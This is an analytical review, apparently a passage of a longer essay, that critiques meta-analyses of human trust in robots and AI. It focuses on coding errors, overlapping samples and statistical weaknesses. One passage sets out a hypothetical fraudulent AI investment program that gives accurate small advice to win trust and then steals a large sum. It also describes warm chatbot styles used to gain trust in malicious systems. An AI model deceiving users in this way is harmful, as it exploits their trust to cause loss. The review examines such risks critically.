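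The two new factors, satisfaction and performance expectancy, are also odd examples of human factors. In research on technology acceptance, performance expectancy is the belief that a technology will help the user do a task better. That is nearly the same as trust in Lee and See's sense, so a correlation between the two may largely come from measuring the same thing twice. Satisfaction with an interaction is partly a judgment of the robot, and people may be satisfied because they trusted it. Age and personality have neither problem. If satisfaction and performance expectancy were counted as opinions of the robot, the case that the user's own characteristics matter would be weaker.

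*Between Fear and Trust* lists culture among the user's characteristics, which raises the coding problem again. If Hancock, Kessler and colleagues moved culture there from the environmental group, some of the new evidence for human factors was previously counted as evidence for environmental ones.

The update is also not an independent test of the 2011 ranking. Its reference list includes at least three studies that supplied effects in 2011: the comparison of older and younger adults, the comparison of Chinese and German participants, and the study of a robot health assistant. If the new averages also include these studies, the two meta-analyses would partly agree even if the newer studies did not support the ranking.

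Effect sizes that later papers attribute to the update may be unreliable. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, used such figures to test a computer simulation. The paper describes the update's sample as 69 studies with 7,769 participants in one place and as 142 studies with 7,458 participants in another. The second pair of numbers sums six categories of factor, so it counts a study once for each category it appears in. Counting participants more than once should not produce a smaller total, which suggests that at least one description is wrong.

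### A separate sample of robot studies

McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, searched only for papers published between January 2011 and June 2020, so their sample doesn't overlap with that of the 2011 meta-analysis. They narrowed 5,309 records to 85 candidate articles, but only 21 reported enough data to compute an effect size. This could bias the average upwards if researchers report full statistics more often when they find an effect.

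The 21 studies supplied 36 effects. Many compare a plain or unfavourable version of a robot with one that people might be expected to trust more, such as a robot with a bad reputation with one that has a good reputation. The average effect was g = .36 (95% confidence interval .13 to .59). The prediction interval ran from −.74 to 1.45, so a new study could plausibly find a large effect in either direction.

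McKenna and colleagues then removed four outlying effects, two strongly positive and two negative. The average barely changed, to .33, but the prediction interval narrowed to between −.12 and .78, and I² fell from 70% to 32%. They acknowledge that removing outliers is controversial. Removing the least consistent results always makes the rest look more consistent, and nothing in the paper shows that the three studies behind those effects were faulty, so the original, wider interval is the better guide to the effect another robot might have.

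The researchers were mainly interested in vulnerability. They sorted the studies into four situations in which a person might feel vulnerable, and estimated the average effect in each after removing outliers. The intervals in this table come from their standard errors.

| Situation | Effects | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on a robot of uncertain competence | 15 | .49 | .24 to .74 |
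| Giving a robot personal information | 7 | .26 | −.13 to .65 |
| Risking money in a game | 10 | .26 | −.01 to .53 |
| Being close to a large, heavy robot | 3 | .13 | −.44 to .70 |

Only the first average is clearly above zero. McKenna and colleagues conclude that research should focus on improving robot performance where users are unsure how reliable the robot will be. That conclusion doesn't follow from their results, although it looks like new support for the 2011 ranking.

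The paper does not show that the first situation differs from the others, because the test of the differences between the averages was not significant (p = .53). The gap between the first situation and the money games, for example, is .23, with an interval of about −.14 to .60. The paper's significant result (p < .001) comes from a test of whether all four averages are zero, not whether they differ from one another.

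A more basic problem is that the studies in the first group hardly varied performance. The label describes the participant's situation, and the experimenters mostly changed something else:

- the robot's voice or gaze
- whether a robot or a tablet gave the instructions
- whether the robot made "vulnerable" comments during a game
- how much information the participant received

One study compared an algorithm that learned with one that did not. Its effect, 3.03, was the largest in the sample, and it was one of the four that McKenna and colleagues removed. The average of .49 therefore mostly reflects how robots talk, look and present information, which are closer to attributes than to performance in the 2011 scheme.

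(The number of effects in the first row is also uncertain. The paper's list of individual effects has 13 for this situation, or 12 without the outlier, instead of 15.)

The evidence on large robots is too limited to support the suggestion by McKenna and colleagues that people find them hard to trust. The average of .13 comes from three effects, none of which compares a large robot with a small one. One comes from an experiment in which a robot asked people to let it into a dormitory. The paper lists this study under large robots in its tables but under requests for personal information in its text.

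### Trust when nothing is at stake

McKenna and colleagues began from the criticism that researchers routinely define trust in terms of vulnerability but pay little attention to whether their participants are vulnerable. For example, a participant might watch a robot sort boxes in a laboratory and then rate how much she trusts it. She receives the same payment whatever the robot does, and the robot can't reach her. She can judge whether it works and whether she likes it, but she takes no risk by rating it highly.

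If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, as Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define it, this study may have measured only an opinion that could lead to trust. The study fits Lee and See's definition better, because they define trust as an attitude, and people can hold an attitude before they have to act on it, just as a healthy person can trust a surgeon. A participant's rating would then be a forecast of how they would feel in a risky situation. But people may forecast badly, especially about machines they have known for ten minutes, and a questionnaire given in safe conditions can't show how badly.

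Experiments could settle this by giving people the same robot and task with different stakes. None of the 36 comparisons in the meta-analysis does so. One original study, which used a card game, did vary the risk, but the two effects the meta-analysis took from it compare different kinds of information from the robot. The four situations also differ in their robots, tasks and measures of trust, so even a clear difference between them would not show that vulnerability was the cause.

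Economic games come closest to creating real stakes, though small ones, because a participant who misjudges the partner loses something. In a typical trust game, a player decides how much money to give a partner, who may or may not return a fair share. In one of the pooled studies, people who had good past experiences with an artificial partner trusted it more than people who had bad ones (g = .32). In another, a good reputation had an effect of .50.

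Physical risk is harder to study. McKenna and colleagues explain that safety guidelines call for an automatic stop or an operator who can take control of the robot. A participant who knows about these precautions may be trusting the experimenter as much as the robot.

### Humanlike robots and children

In *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021) separated two kinds of trust that studies of adults often combine. Social trust is the belief that the robot will keep its word, and studies measured it by the secrets or personal information children shared. Competency trust is the belief that the robot is capable or reliable, and studies measured it, for instance, by whether a child followed the robot's instructions or rated it as helpful.

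The researchers found 20 studies, with 52 effects. There were too few on the child or the setting, so they pooled only those on the robot. They coded each comparison as a more robot-like condition against a more humanlike one, and a positive effect means that the humanlike condition scored higher. They ran four models:

| Model | Outcome | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social trust alone | Social trust | .18 | −.02 to .38 |
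| Competency trust alone | Competency trust | .17 | −.07 to .41 |
| Both kinds of trust | Social trust | .18 | −.05 to .40 |
| | Competency trust | −.26 | −.45 to −.07 |
| Social trust and liking | Social trust | .18 | −.19 to .54 |
| | Liking | −.54 | −1.00 to −.09 |

The estimate for social trust is small and positive in every model, but never statistically significant. The estimate for competency trust changes sign, from .17 on its own to −.26 in the combined model. Stower and colleagues emphasise the negative result and suggest that humanlike robots may raise expectations they fail to meet.

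The sign probably changed because the combined model is missing one very large effect from a study of robot errors. The separate models used 14 effects on social trust and 12 on competency trust, 26 in total, but the heterogeneity test for the combined model implies only 25. The competency estimates for the robot's behaviour, its body and comparisons with a human are the same in the separate and combined models. Only the estimate for robot errors changes, from 1.80 in the separate model to .20 in the combined one.

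That effect is suspicious anyway. Stower and colleagues coded errors as humanlike because earlier research had found that people see robots as more human when they make mistakes. An estimate of 1.80 therefore means that children thought a robot far more competent after it made an error. But only two studies measured competency trust after errors. One reported no consistent difference, and the other reported that the robot lost credibility when its hint in a game turned out to be wrong. A loss of credibility should have produced a negative effect, so someone may have reversed the sign. Stower and colleagues call the result surprising and warn that it rests on only three effects.

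The negative estimate of −.26 is also uncertain. When the researchers analysed each kind of robot feature separately, only behaviour had a significant negative effect on competency trust (−.31), and all the behaviour effects came from one study.

The result for liking is weak evidence about humanlike design. Part of it comes from studies that compared a robot with a person, in which children liked the robot much more (−1.01). Another part comes from a single comparison of different bodies (−1.10). For humanlike behaviour, which a designer can more easily change, the estimate was .10 and not significant. Half of the effects on social trust also came from comparisons with a person.

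The studies were too small to detect effects of this size. Those that compared separate groups of children on social trust had an average of 34 participants. If the true effect is .18, a study of that size has about an 11% chance of detecting it, and would need 491 children in each condition to reach the usual 80%. Most of the studies also used humanoid robots, mainly a model called NAO, and only two followed children over several sessions. The studies don't establish whether children trust a humanlike robot more or less once the novelty has worn off.

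### Repairing trust after errors

Neither McKenna and colleagues nor Stower and colleagues pooled experiments on how a robot can regain trust, and individual experiments have produced mixed results. Kalluri describes a 2023 study by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot let people down three times. None of its apologies, denials, explanations or promises fully restored its trustworthiness. *Between Fear and Trust* describes a study by Cameron and colleagues (2021) in which a robot that showed more positive emotion and apologised for its mistakes increased users' trust and their intention to use it again.

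These findings are compatible, because an apology can leave people more trusting than silence would without fully restoring their original trust. A meta-analysis would have to separate the comparison with silence from the comparison with trust before the failure. It would also need a group that saw the robot fail and then work normally without apologising, because good performance alone may restore some trust.

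The average effect of an apology may also depend on who receives it. In later work by Esterwood and Robert, also described by Kalluri, apologies worked better on people who thought robots could feel emotions, and explanations worked better on people who thought robots acted intentionally. A pooled figure could therefore change with the mix of participants, even if every robot said the same words.

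Kalluri also says the 2021 update showed that failures reduce trust about 1.5 times as much as successes build it. Correlations between trust and features of robots or people could not establish such a ratio. Researchers would have to measure the same people's trust before and after individual successes and failures.

Full recovery of trust is not always desirable. If a robot apologises but keeps making the same mistakes, people who trust it as much as before have worse-calibrated trust than those who stay wary. Experiments on trust repair therefore need to report whether the robot improved, as well as whether people trusted it again.

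## The first meta-analysis of trust in AI

By 2021 Hancock and his collaborators had done two meta-analyses of trust in robots and one of trust in automation. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 65 articles on trust in AI. It appeared online in 2021 and in print in 2023. Hancock was one of its four authors, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored the work.

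The first meta-analysis of trust in AI used the same three groups of factors as the earlier meta-analyses. According to McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, its researchers expected AI to differ from automation, which is more static and predictable, and from robots, which have particular roles and settings. AI is more complex, and people encounter it almost everywhere.

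### Which studies qualified

Hancock (2021), in *Trust in AI*, a talk to a National Academies workshop in July 2021, listed six criteria for including a study:

- It came from a peer-reviewed journal or the proceedings of a conference.
- Trust in AI was the outcome in at least one analysis.
- It reported enough statistics to compute an effect size.
- Its participants did not come from a vulnerable population, such as medical patients or people under 18.
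- It was available in English.
- Its data entered the meta-analysis only once, even if the researchers had published them twice.

The first criterion rules out unpublished dissertations such as Ross's, which supplied part of the 2011 evidence. Journals tend to prefer significant results, so an average of published studies may be too high. The fourth criterion means that the results do not cover hospital patients, who may have more at stake in trusting a diagnostic program than healthy volunteers do.

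The second criterion is looser than the 2011 one, which required an experimental manipulation and participants who watched or interacted with a robot. Under the new criterion, a survey about a system that respondents had never used could qualify. The criterion also doesn't specify how researchers had to measure trust. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites Kaplan and colleagues for the point that many studies of system performance treat trust as reliance or compliance. If the meta-analysis included such studies, its averages combine what people say about a machine with what they do with it, which are only weakly related.

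For the third criterion, Kaplan and colleagues accepted several statistics, including F, which doesn't show the direction of a difference. If two groups of 50 people differ in trust with F = 9, then t is either 3 or −3, and d, which is roughly 2t/√100, is either .60 or −.60. The analyst has to look up the group means to find out which. Signs may have gone missing in 2011, so it would be worth checking them here, and Hancock told the workshop that all the data were open for inspection.

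### What counted as AI before 2021

The evidence predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so the "chatbots" in this meta-analysis are older programs. Its reference list includes a 2017 article about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant.

*Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025), which includes a later meta-analysis of 104 articles, draws on Kaplan and colleagues, among others, to define AI. Under this definition, AI is software that pursues objectives set by people and imitates human decision-making by learning, reasoning and making predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition excludes programs that only follow fixed rules.

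Participants in an experiment can seldom tell whether a computer learned to make the recommendations it gives them, and often it did not. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on explanations and trust, found that most papers did not clearly specify the underlying model, often because the researchers had simulated it. This kind of simulation, called a "Wizard of Oz" study, lets researchers decide exactly when the "AI" makes a mistake. *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust* (2020), an experiment that compared trust in people with trust in AI, suggests that later studies use real decision-support systems and pay participants for correct decisions.

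So much of the research from this period probably measured how people respond to something a researcher described as AI. Better software does not automatically make such results obsolete, since the studies may not have involved any actual AI software. But the results do depend on what participants expected AI to be able to do in 2020 or earlier, which is one reason to be careful about applying them to current assistants.

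### The factors that predicted trust

All three groups of factors predicted trust significantly. McGrath and colleagues pick out these factors as especially influential or relevant:

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Human | competence, expertise, culture, gender |
| AI | performance, reliability, human-centred language, anthropomorphism (humanlike qualities), perceived transparency |
| Context | length of the team relationship, level of risk |

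*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the meta-analysis, lonely people trusted AI less. People who like innovation trusted it more, as did people from cultures with high uncertainty avoidance (a strong dislike of ambiguous situations).

Kaplan and colleagues emphasised that some of the significant factors do not affect how well the AI performs. For example, people tend to trust a program more if it gives the same answers in a friendlier, more human style. The 2011 experiments had already found an effect of robots' attributes, and the 2016 experiments had found an effect of human factors. The new result was that all three groups of factors were significant in a sample devoted to AI.

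McGrath and colleagues contrast this with the 2011 finding that human and environmental factors had little influence on trust in robots, and infer that people trust different technologies for different reasons. The contrast is weak evidence for this inference, because the 2011 analysis included few studies of human or environmental factors, and the updated robot meta-analysis also found significant effects of human factors. Ten more years of experiments could explain the change just as well as a difference between robots and AI.

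Several of the individual results may depend heavily on which studies were available.

**Gender.** Li and colleagues describe a survey in 17 countries that generally found minimal differences in trust between men and women, except in the United States, Singapore, Israel and South Korea. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of 30 years of research, reports that 92% of the samples in trust studies are Western. If many of those are American, gender could have a significant effect in a pooled average but make little difference in most of the world.

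The healthcare review gives Germany as an example of a culture with high uncertainty avoidance, and mentions that German participants reported more trust than Japanese ones. But Japan scores well above Germany on Geert Hofstede's index, the best-known measure of uncertainty avoidance, so this comparison would link higher uncertainty avoidance to less trust. Germany and Japan also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of uncertainty avoidance.

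Experts can adjust their trust by examining an AI's explanations, while novices often miss its errors and rely on it too much, according to studies reviewed in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*. Expertise might therefore raise trust in a good system and lower it in a bad one, and a pooled average would hide both effects. Finding this pattern requires studies that vary expertise and reliability together. The same survey cites Kaplan and colleagues as saying that researchers had largely not studied such interactions.

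The healthcare review describes evidence that trust peaks after two or three years of use and is about 18% lower among people with more than five years' experience. A single correlation cannot show this rise and fall. Most studies of how trust changes last only hours, so they could miss the decline.

Afroogh and colleagues (2024) report in *Trust in AI*, a literature review, that higher risk leads to lower trust, but this finding is hard to interpret. A navigation program that is right 95% of the time is equally accurate whether a driver is taking someone to hospital or going to dinner. If she reports less trust on the way to hospital, she may be describing her willingness to be vulnerable, which is how Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust, rather than a lower opinion of the program.

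### Experiments, correlations and thin evidence

Kaplan and colleagues kept experimental and correlational results separate. In the summary diagram that Hancock showed the workshop, bold type marks a significant experimental ("pairwise") effect and italics mark a significant correlation. Two other symbols show whether anyone had examined the factor in each kind of study. Readers can therefore distinguish a factor that researchers tested without finding an effect from one that nobody had tested. The markings do not show the size of an effect or the number of studies behind it.

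"Pairwise" also includes comparisons that aren't true experiments. Researchers can randomly assign people to a reliable or unreliable program, a humanlike or plain one, or a risky or safe task, but they can't assign gender, culture or loneliness, so the effects of those factors have the same weakness as survey correlations.

Hancock called the rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare" and said more studies were needed to stabilise the results. He named contextual effects and teams of people and AI as perhaps the least studied areas. The claim that all three groups of factors matter partly depends on contextual factors such as risk and the length of the team relationship, but the evidence for these is probably among the weakest. Few AI researchers are likely to have measured traits such as loneliness.

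A factor can be significant based on only two studies. Suppose two experiments with 100 people each find effects of .40 and .60. A fixed-effect analysis, which counts only sampling error, gives an average of .50 with a 95% interval of .22 to .78. The Hartung–Knapp interval, which is meant for generalising to new studies, runs from −.77 to 1.77. It is so wide because two results, even ones that agree closely, are almost useless for estimating how much a third might differ.

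Testing many factors also makes false positives more likely. If an analyst examines 20 factors in both kinds of study and none has an effect, about two of the 40 tests will still be significant at the usual 5% level. False positives could not account for a well-replicated factor such as reliability, which Hancock said remained critical, but they are a reason to wait for more evidence on the narrower traits.

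### Chatbots, robots, vehicles and plain algorithms

Kaplan and colleagues also compared four uses of AI: chatbots, robots, automated vehicles, and algorithms with no body or character. They treated the use as a possible moderator, testing whether a factor affects trust more in one kind of system than in another. This is a separate question from which kind people trust most, since people might trust robots more than plain algorithms on average yet respond equally strongly to errors by either.

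McGrath and colleagues give an example of a possible moderator effect, in which anthropomorphism contributes to trust in both robots and disembodied algorithms but matters more for robots. That would make sense, because a robot's face and movements give people more to respond to than a line of text does. Yu also takes the meta-analysis to suggest that how an AI is presented may change what earns trust, though this still needs testing one factor at a time.

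Comparing broad averages can mislead because researchers ask different questions about different machines. In an invented example, humanlike wording has an effect of .30 and reliability an effect of .80, whatever the machine. Ten chatbot studies, eight on wording and two on reliability, would average .40, while ten vehicle studies with the opposite mix would average .70. The use of the AI would seem to matter a great deal even though it made no difference. To rule this out, an analyst has to compare the same factor across uses, but dividing 65 articles among four uses, two kinds of study and a long list of factors leaves few for each comparison.

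This meta-analysis is also harder to compare with the ones on robots because it includes robots. An experiment with a robot that learns could qualify for both kinds of meta-analysis.

### Raising and lowering trust by design

Kaplan and colleagues said their practical aim was to let designers build systems that "elicit higher or lower levels of trust, as they require". Calibrating trust means lowering it when people trust a machine too much. Designers can choose a system's wording, appearance and explanations, but they can't control other factors, such as the user's gender or culture.

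Even the factors they control may raise or lower trust by the same amount whether the program is right or wrong. Suppose a user rates her trust at 6 out of 7 when a program is right and 5 when it is wrong. If colder wording lowers those ratings to 5 and 4, she trusts the correct answers less too and is no better at spotting the errors. She needs information that varies with the program's accuracy. Uncertainty estimates can provide it, but the healthcare review warns that clinicians may treat a 51% and a 95% probability of pneumonia as much the same evidence if the display doesn't make the difference clear.

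A designer also needs to know how much trust a system deserves. Hancock asked how anyone could establish objective levels of reliability for AI. Ross could choose how often her decision aids were right, but the reliability of an automated car depends on the road and the weather. The National Academies report cites conflicting evidence on whether matching trust to reliability improves performance. If a person and a machine fail on the same cases, knowing when to distrust the machine is little help, because the person has no better answer. It can also make sense to rely on a machine that does a task worse than a person would, if that frees the person for something more important.

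Near the end of his talk, Hancock raised a more serious concern, that the model could be used to increase trust "even in Malevolent Systems!" The meta-analysis did not test this possible misuse. Afroogh and colleagues note that factors unrelated to a system's capabilities can change how much people trust it without changing its trustworthiness. A fraudster can therefore give a chatbot the same warm, humanlike manner as an honest company would.

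Trust based on performance does not fully protect people either. A fraudulent investment program could give accurate advice on small sums for months before stealing a large one. Lee and See distinguished a machine's performance from its purpose, which is what its designers intended it to do, and a good record is mainly evidence of performance. An experiment to test Hancock's warning would have to give honest and deceptive systems the same friendly manner and early record, then measure whether participants noticed any difference before they lost anything.

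## A larger meta-analysis of trust in AI from 2025

In January 2025 Yu submitted a doctoral thesis at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Its first essay pools 592 effects from 120 studies in 104 articles. About three-quarters of the articles appeared in 2021 or later, too late to be included in the first meta-analysis of trust in AI.

Yu and two co-authors presented versions of the essay at the Academy of Management's 2023 meeting and at a conference in Shenzhen in 2024. Thesis examiners have read it, but it has not appeared in a journal. Its text is inconsistent with its tables in several places, and the figures below come from the tables.

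### Selecting and coding the studies

Yu searched seven databases for articles published by April 2023 that combined "trust" with terms such as "machine learning", "intelligent agent" and "expert system". Many expert systems only follow fixed rules, so they fall outside the thesis's own definition of AI. Of 1,191 records, 236 dealt with individuals' trust in AI. Sixty-seven of these had data on trust but too few statistics to compute a correlation. They made up about two in five of the articles that otherwise qualified, so the missing statistics could bias the averages upwards, as in McKenna and colleagues' robot sample.

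According to the thesis, the sample contains no unpublished papers, but the list of articles includes at least four theses and dissertations. Including them is a small advantage, since students usually have to write up their results whether or not they are significant.

Yu and a co-author independently coded the same 30% of the articles, then divided up the rest. They agreed well on the shared articles, with an average kappa of .88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Yu alone sorted the variables into factors, and the thesis reports no agreement figure for that step. The scheme has four groups instead of three because it separates the task from the wider context.

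### Correcting for unreliable questionnaires

Random error in a questionnaire weakens its correlation with anything else. Yu corrected for this with a standard formula:

ρ = r / √(reliability of the factor's measure × reliability of the trust measure)

Suppose a survey finds r = .50, and the two questionnaires have reliabilities of .80 and .88. The corrected correlation is .50/√(.80 × .88), or .60. If the researcher had manipulated the factor instead of measuring it, Yu would have given it a reliability of 1, and the result would be .53. The correction therefore raises survey correlations more than experimental ones. In practice, the largest increase was only .07. Where an article gave no reliability for its trust questionnaire, Yu used the average from other studies, .88 or .90.

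### The ranked factors

This table ranks every factor with at least three effects. The 95% intervals allow for differences between studies, unlike those published in 2011.

| Factor | Group | k | People | ρ | 95% interval | 80% credibility interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability | Trustworthiness | 8 | 2,389 | .70 | .61 to .79 | .56 to .85 | 88% |
| Attitude to technology | Human | 8 | 2,603 | .65 | .37 to .93 | .18 to 1.11 | 98% |
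| Social influence | Context | 9 | 3,497 | .57 | .49 to .65 | .44 to .71 | 83% |
| Ability to understand the AI | Human | 3 | 410 | .51 | −.14 to 1.16 | .03 to .98 | 94% |
| Similarity of person and AI | Task | 4 | 888 | .46 | −.32 to 1.25 | −.34 to 1.27 | 99% |
| Information quality | AI | 23 | 4,566 | .37 | .26 to .48 | .04 to .70 | 92% |
| Emotion | Human | 6 | 2,702 | .34 | −.09 to .77 | −.27 to .95 | 99% |
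| Anthropomorphism | AI | 27 | 10,816 | .32 | .22 to .42 | .00 to .64 | 96% |
| Interaction quality | AI | 11 | 2,293 | .31 | .10 to .53 | −.11 to .74 | 95% |
| Task performer (AI or human) | Task | 31 | 15,434 | .28 | .18 to .39 | −.09 to .65 | 98% |
| Perceived benevolence | Trustworthiness | 6 | 759 | .27 | .13 to .41 | .14 to .40 | 47% |
| Transparency | AI | 66 | 13,268 | .26 | .21 to .31 | .01 to .51 | 89% |
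| Propensity to trust | Human | 12 | 3,413 | .25 | .09 to .41 | −.09 to .58 | 93% |
| Attitude to AI | Human | 20 | 6,775 | .25 | .13 to .36 | −.07 to .56 | 95% |
| Performance | AI | 68 | 24,906 | .24 | .18 to .30 | −.09 to .56 | 96% |
| Experience with AI | Human | 24 | 6,924 | .20 | .09 to .31 | −.14 to .54 | 95% |
| Perceived integrity | Trustworthiness | 12 | 2,623 | .20 | .06 to .34 | −.08 to .49 | 89% |
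| Emotional stability | Human | 6 | 2,081 | .11 | .06 to .17 | .11 to .11 | 0% |
| Extraversion | Human | 5 | 1,833 | .11 | −.01 to .22 | −.01 to .22 | 60% |
| Agreeableness | Human | 5 | 1,833 | .10 | .06 to .15 | .10 to .10 | 0% |
| Experience with technology | Human | 4 | 1,196 | .09 | .02 to .17 | .09 to .09 | 0% |
| Experience with the task | Human | 10 | 3,122 | .08 | .00 to .16 | −.05 to .21 | 71% |
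| Openness | Human | 5 | 1,833 | .04 | −.26 to .35 | −.31 to .40 | 93% |
| Gender (positive: women trust more) | Human | 17 | 3,893 | .04 | −.01 to .10 | −.06 to .15 | 55% |
| Task complexity | Task | 4 | 1,041 | .04 | −.07 to .15 | .01 to .07 | 7% |
| Task risk | Task | 18 | 10,779 | .03 | −.07 to .13 | −.23 to .29 | 95% |
| Education | Human | 8 | 2,451 | .01 | −.10 to .13 | −.16 to .18 | 77% |
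| Task uncertainty | Task | 4 | 754 | .00 | −.01 to .00 | .00 to .00 | 0% |
| Age | Human | 22 | 5,686 | −.01 | −.07 to .04 | −.14 to .12 | 68% |
| Conscientiousness | Human | 13 | 2,273 | −.05 | −.14 to .03 | −.19 to .09 | 56% |

(Some intervals go above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The formula does not know this, and it happens where few studies disagree widely. Negative values of I² appear here as 0%.)

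The top three factors are all self-reported opinions or attitudes. Social influence, for example, is a person's impression that people who matter to them think they should use the AI. Perceived ability overlaps with trust itself, as performance expectancy did in the 2021 robot update. These correlations are a poor guide to how much trust would change if a company improved its software or persuaded a user's colleagues to recommend it.

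The order of the factors in the middle of the table means little, because the 95% intervals from information quality (.37) down to perceived integrity (.20) all overlap one another. The factors are also not clearly separate, since Yu counts an AI's accuracy as performance but the precision of its information as information quality.

The larger sample gives the clearest results for factors with many studies. The average correlation between transparency and trust has a 95% interval of only .21 to .31. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) also found a moderate positive correlation for explainability, a related idea. The average for performance is similarly precise, but the effect varies widely. If the true correlations follow a normal distribution, about one in six would be negative, so in some settings people would trust a better-performing AI less.

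*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* included gender and risk among the factors that predicted trust, but in the 2025 meta-analysis their effects average .04 and .03, and neither is significant. The 18 effects on task risk don't support Afroogh and colleagues' statement that higher risk lowers trust.

### Signs, zeros and repeated participants

The average for emotion may mix effects with opposite signs, because the factor includes positive feelings as well as discomfort and fear, and Yu does not say in the thesis whether one set was reversed before averaging. Attitude to AI may have the same problem, since it covers both acceptance of AI and the belief that AI is a threat. If the threat scores were not reversed, they would pull the average down, which could help explain why attitude to technology in general seems to matter so much more (.65) than attitude to AI (.25).

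The thesis does not give the direction of the coding for the task performer. The average of .28 is equivalent to a d of .58, a substantial difference, but it could mean that participants trusted AI either more or less than people. One of the pooled articles is titled "Artificial Intelligence Is Trusted Less than a Doctor in Medical Treatment Decisions", but one study in one setting does not establish the sign of the average.

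The four correlations for task uncertainty are suspiciously similar, all almost exactly zero. With about 190 people per study, sampling error alone should spread them by about .07 around their mean. If the samples were independent, correlations this close together would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. A coder may have entered zeros for results that an article described only as non-significant.

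The thesis defines k as the number of studies and reports a k of 66 for transparency, but its own list has only 36 sources on transparency. The whole sample contains only 16 more studies than articles, so those 36 sources could supply at most 52 independent studies. If the list is complete, some participants must therefore be counted more than once, which makes the published interval too narrow. The effect is probably small for transparency, because 36 independent studies with the same spread would give an interval of about .19 to .33.

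### Trust and worse decisions

Yu found enough studies to pool only one consequence of trust, how well people did the task. People who trusted the AI more tended to make worse decisions, with a correlation of ρ = −.38 (95% interval −.50 to −.26) based on four effects and 1,218 participants.

The four effects come from two articles. In one, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), participants chose ingredients for nutritious meals with an AI's help, and those who trusted it more relied more on its wrong predictions. (This article is missing from the thesis's list of included studies.) In the other, by Leichtmann and colleagues (2023), participants who trusted the AI more made more mistakes in a classification task.

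Whether trust correlates with better or worse performance depends on how good the AI is compared with the person. Someone who would get 70% of the answers right alone will score lower if she follows an AI that is right half the time, but higher if it is right 90% of the time. An experimenter who includes many AI errors to study overtrust is therefore likely to find that trust correlates with poor performance. Yu also cites a study by Kong and colleagues (2023) in which trust in AI correlated with better performance at work.

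*The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 studies and found that trust and attitudes predicted people's intention to use AI. This result does not conflict with the other two, because people can intend to use AI and still use it badly.

### When the size of an effect changes

Yu tested four possible moderators: how researchers measured trust, what form the AI took, whether the study was a survey or an experiment, and whether it took place online. The categories of AI form come from Glikson and Woolley's 2020 review, *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. A robot has a body, a virtual AI such as a chatbot has an identity but no body, and an embedded AI has neither and works inside another program.

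The thesis prints only the comparisons in which Yu saw a meaningful difference. The number of effects is in brackets.

| Moderator | Factor | Average ρ in each group | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust measure | Performance | attitude .28 (42), intention .23 (8), behaviour .14 (13) | 0.81 | not significant |
| | Age | attitude −.06 (14), behaviour .13 (6) | 1.48 | not significant |
| | Gender | attitude .09 (9), behaviour −.03 (7) | 1.42 | not significant |
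| | Conscientiousness | attitude .04 (6), behaviour −.12 (7) | 1.05 | not significant |
| | Task performer | attitude .07 (14), intention .07 (2), behaviour .47 (10) | 1.17 | not significant |
| Form of AI | Attitude to AI | robot .77 (3), virtual .28 (8), embedded .12 (8) | 13.09 | < .001 |
| | Experience with AI | virtual .39 (6), embedded .09 (17) | 9.06 | < .01 |
| | Age | virtual .15 (3), embedded −.06 (15) | 6.14 | < .05 |
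| Design | Performance | survey .36 (38), experiment .15 (29) | 0.27 | not significant |
| | Interaction quality | survey .42 (6), experiment .09 (5) | 5.63 | < .05 |
| | Transparency | survey .47 (5), experiment .25 (61) | 1.51 | not significant |
| | Experience with AI | survey .47 (5), experiment .09 (19) | 17.97 | < .001 |
| | Task risk | survey −.03 (8), experiment .04 (9) | 4.76 | < .05 |
| Setting | Performance | online .21 (51), offline .40 (7) | 2.52 | not significant |
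| | Information quality | online .34 (18), offline .64 (4) | 2.11 | not significant |
| | Task risk | online .02 (14), offline .59 (3) | 8.03 | < .05 |

Yu judged these differences in two ways. The first was to check whether the groups' intervals overlapped, or whether one group's average fell outside another group's interval. The averages rule is lenient, because it indicates a difference about 17% of the time even when two groups have the same true average and equally precise estimates. The second way was meta-regression, which produced the F tests in the table.

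The results of the two methods differ most for performance. It correlates .36 with trust in surveys and .15 in experiments, and the two intervals (.25 to .47 and .09 to .20) do not overlap, but the F test is far from significant. Weighting may explain this discrepancy, because a few large studies count for more in the group averages than in a random-effects regression. A higher correlation in surveys is plausible, because correlations for automation factors were also higher in surveys than in experiments in 2016.

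Experience with AI has the strongest statistical support. The label "experiment" is misleading here, though, because the .09 is an ordinary correlation from studies that manipulated something other than experience. In a survey of people who already use an AI, trust may also explain their experience, since people who distrusted it would have stopped using it. The difference between virtual and embedded AI (.39 and .09) may reflect the same difference between surveys and experiments, if the surveys were mostly about chatbots and voice assistants.

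The other significant results are fragile. The .77 figure for robots comes from three effects and 213 people, and the offline figure for risk from three effects and 220 people. Some of these results may also be false positives, because thirty factors and four moderators allow up to 120 comparisons, although many had too few studies to test.

The table includes no comparison for anthropomorphism, although McGrath and colleagues gave it as an example of a factor that might matter more for robots. Yu may have found no difference or had too few robot studies to look for one.

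How researchers measured trust did not significantly change the results for any factor. This is only weak evidence that the choice of measure doesn't matter, because questionnaire and behavioural measures of trust correlated at just .26 in the studies that used both.

### Publication bias and outliers

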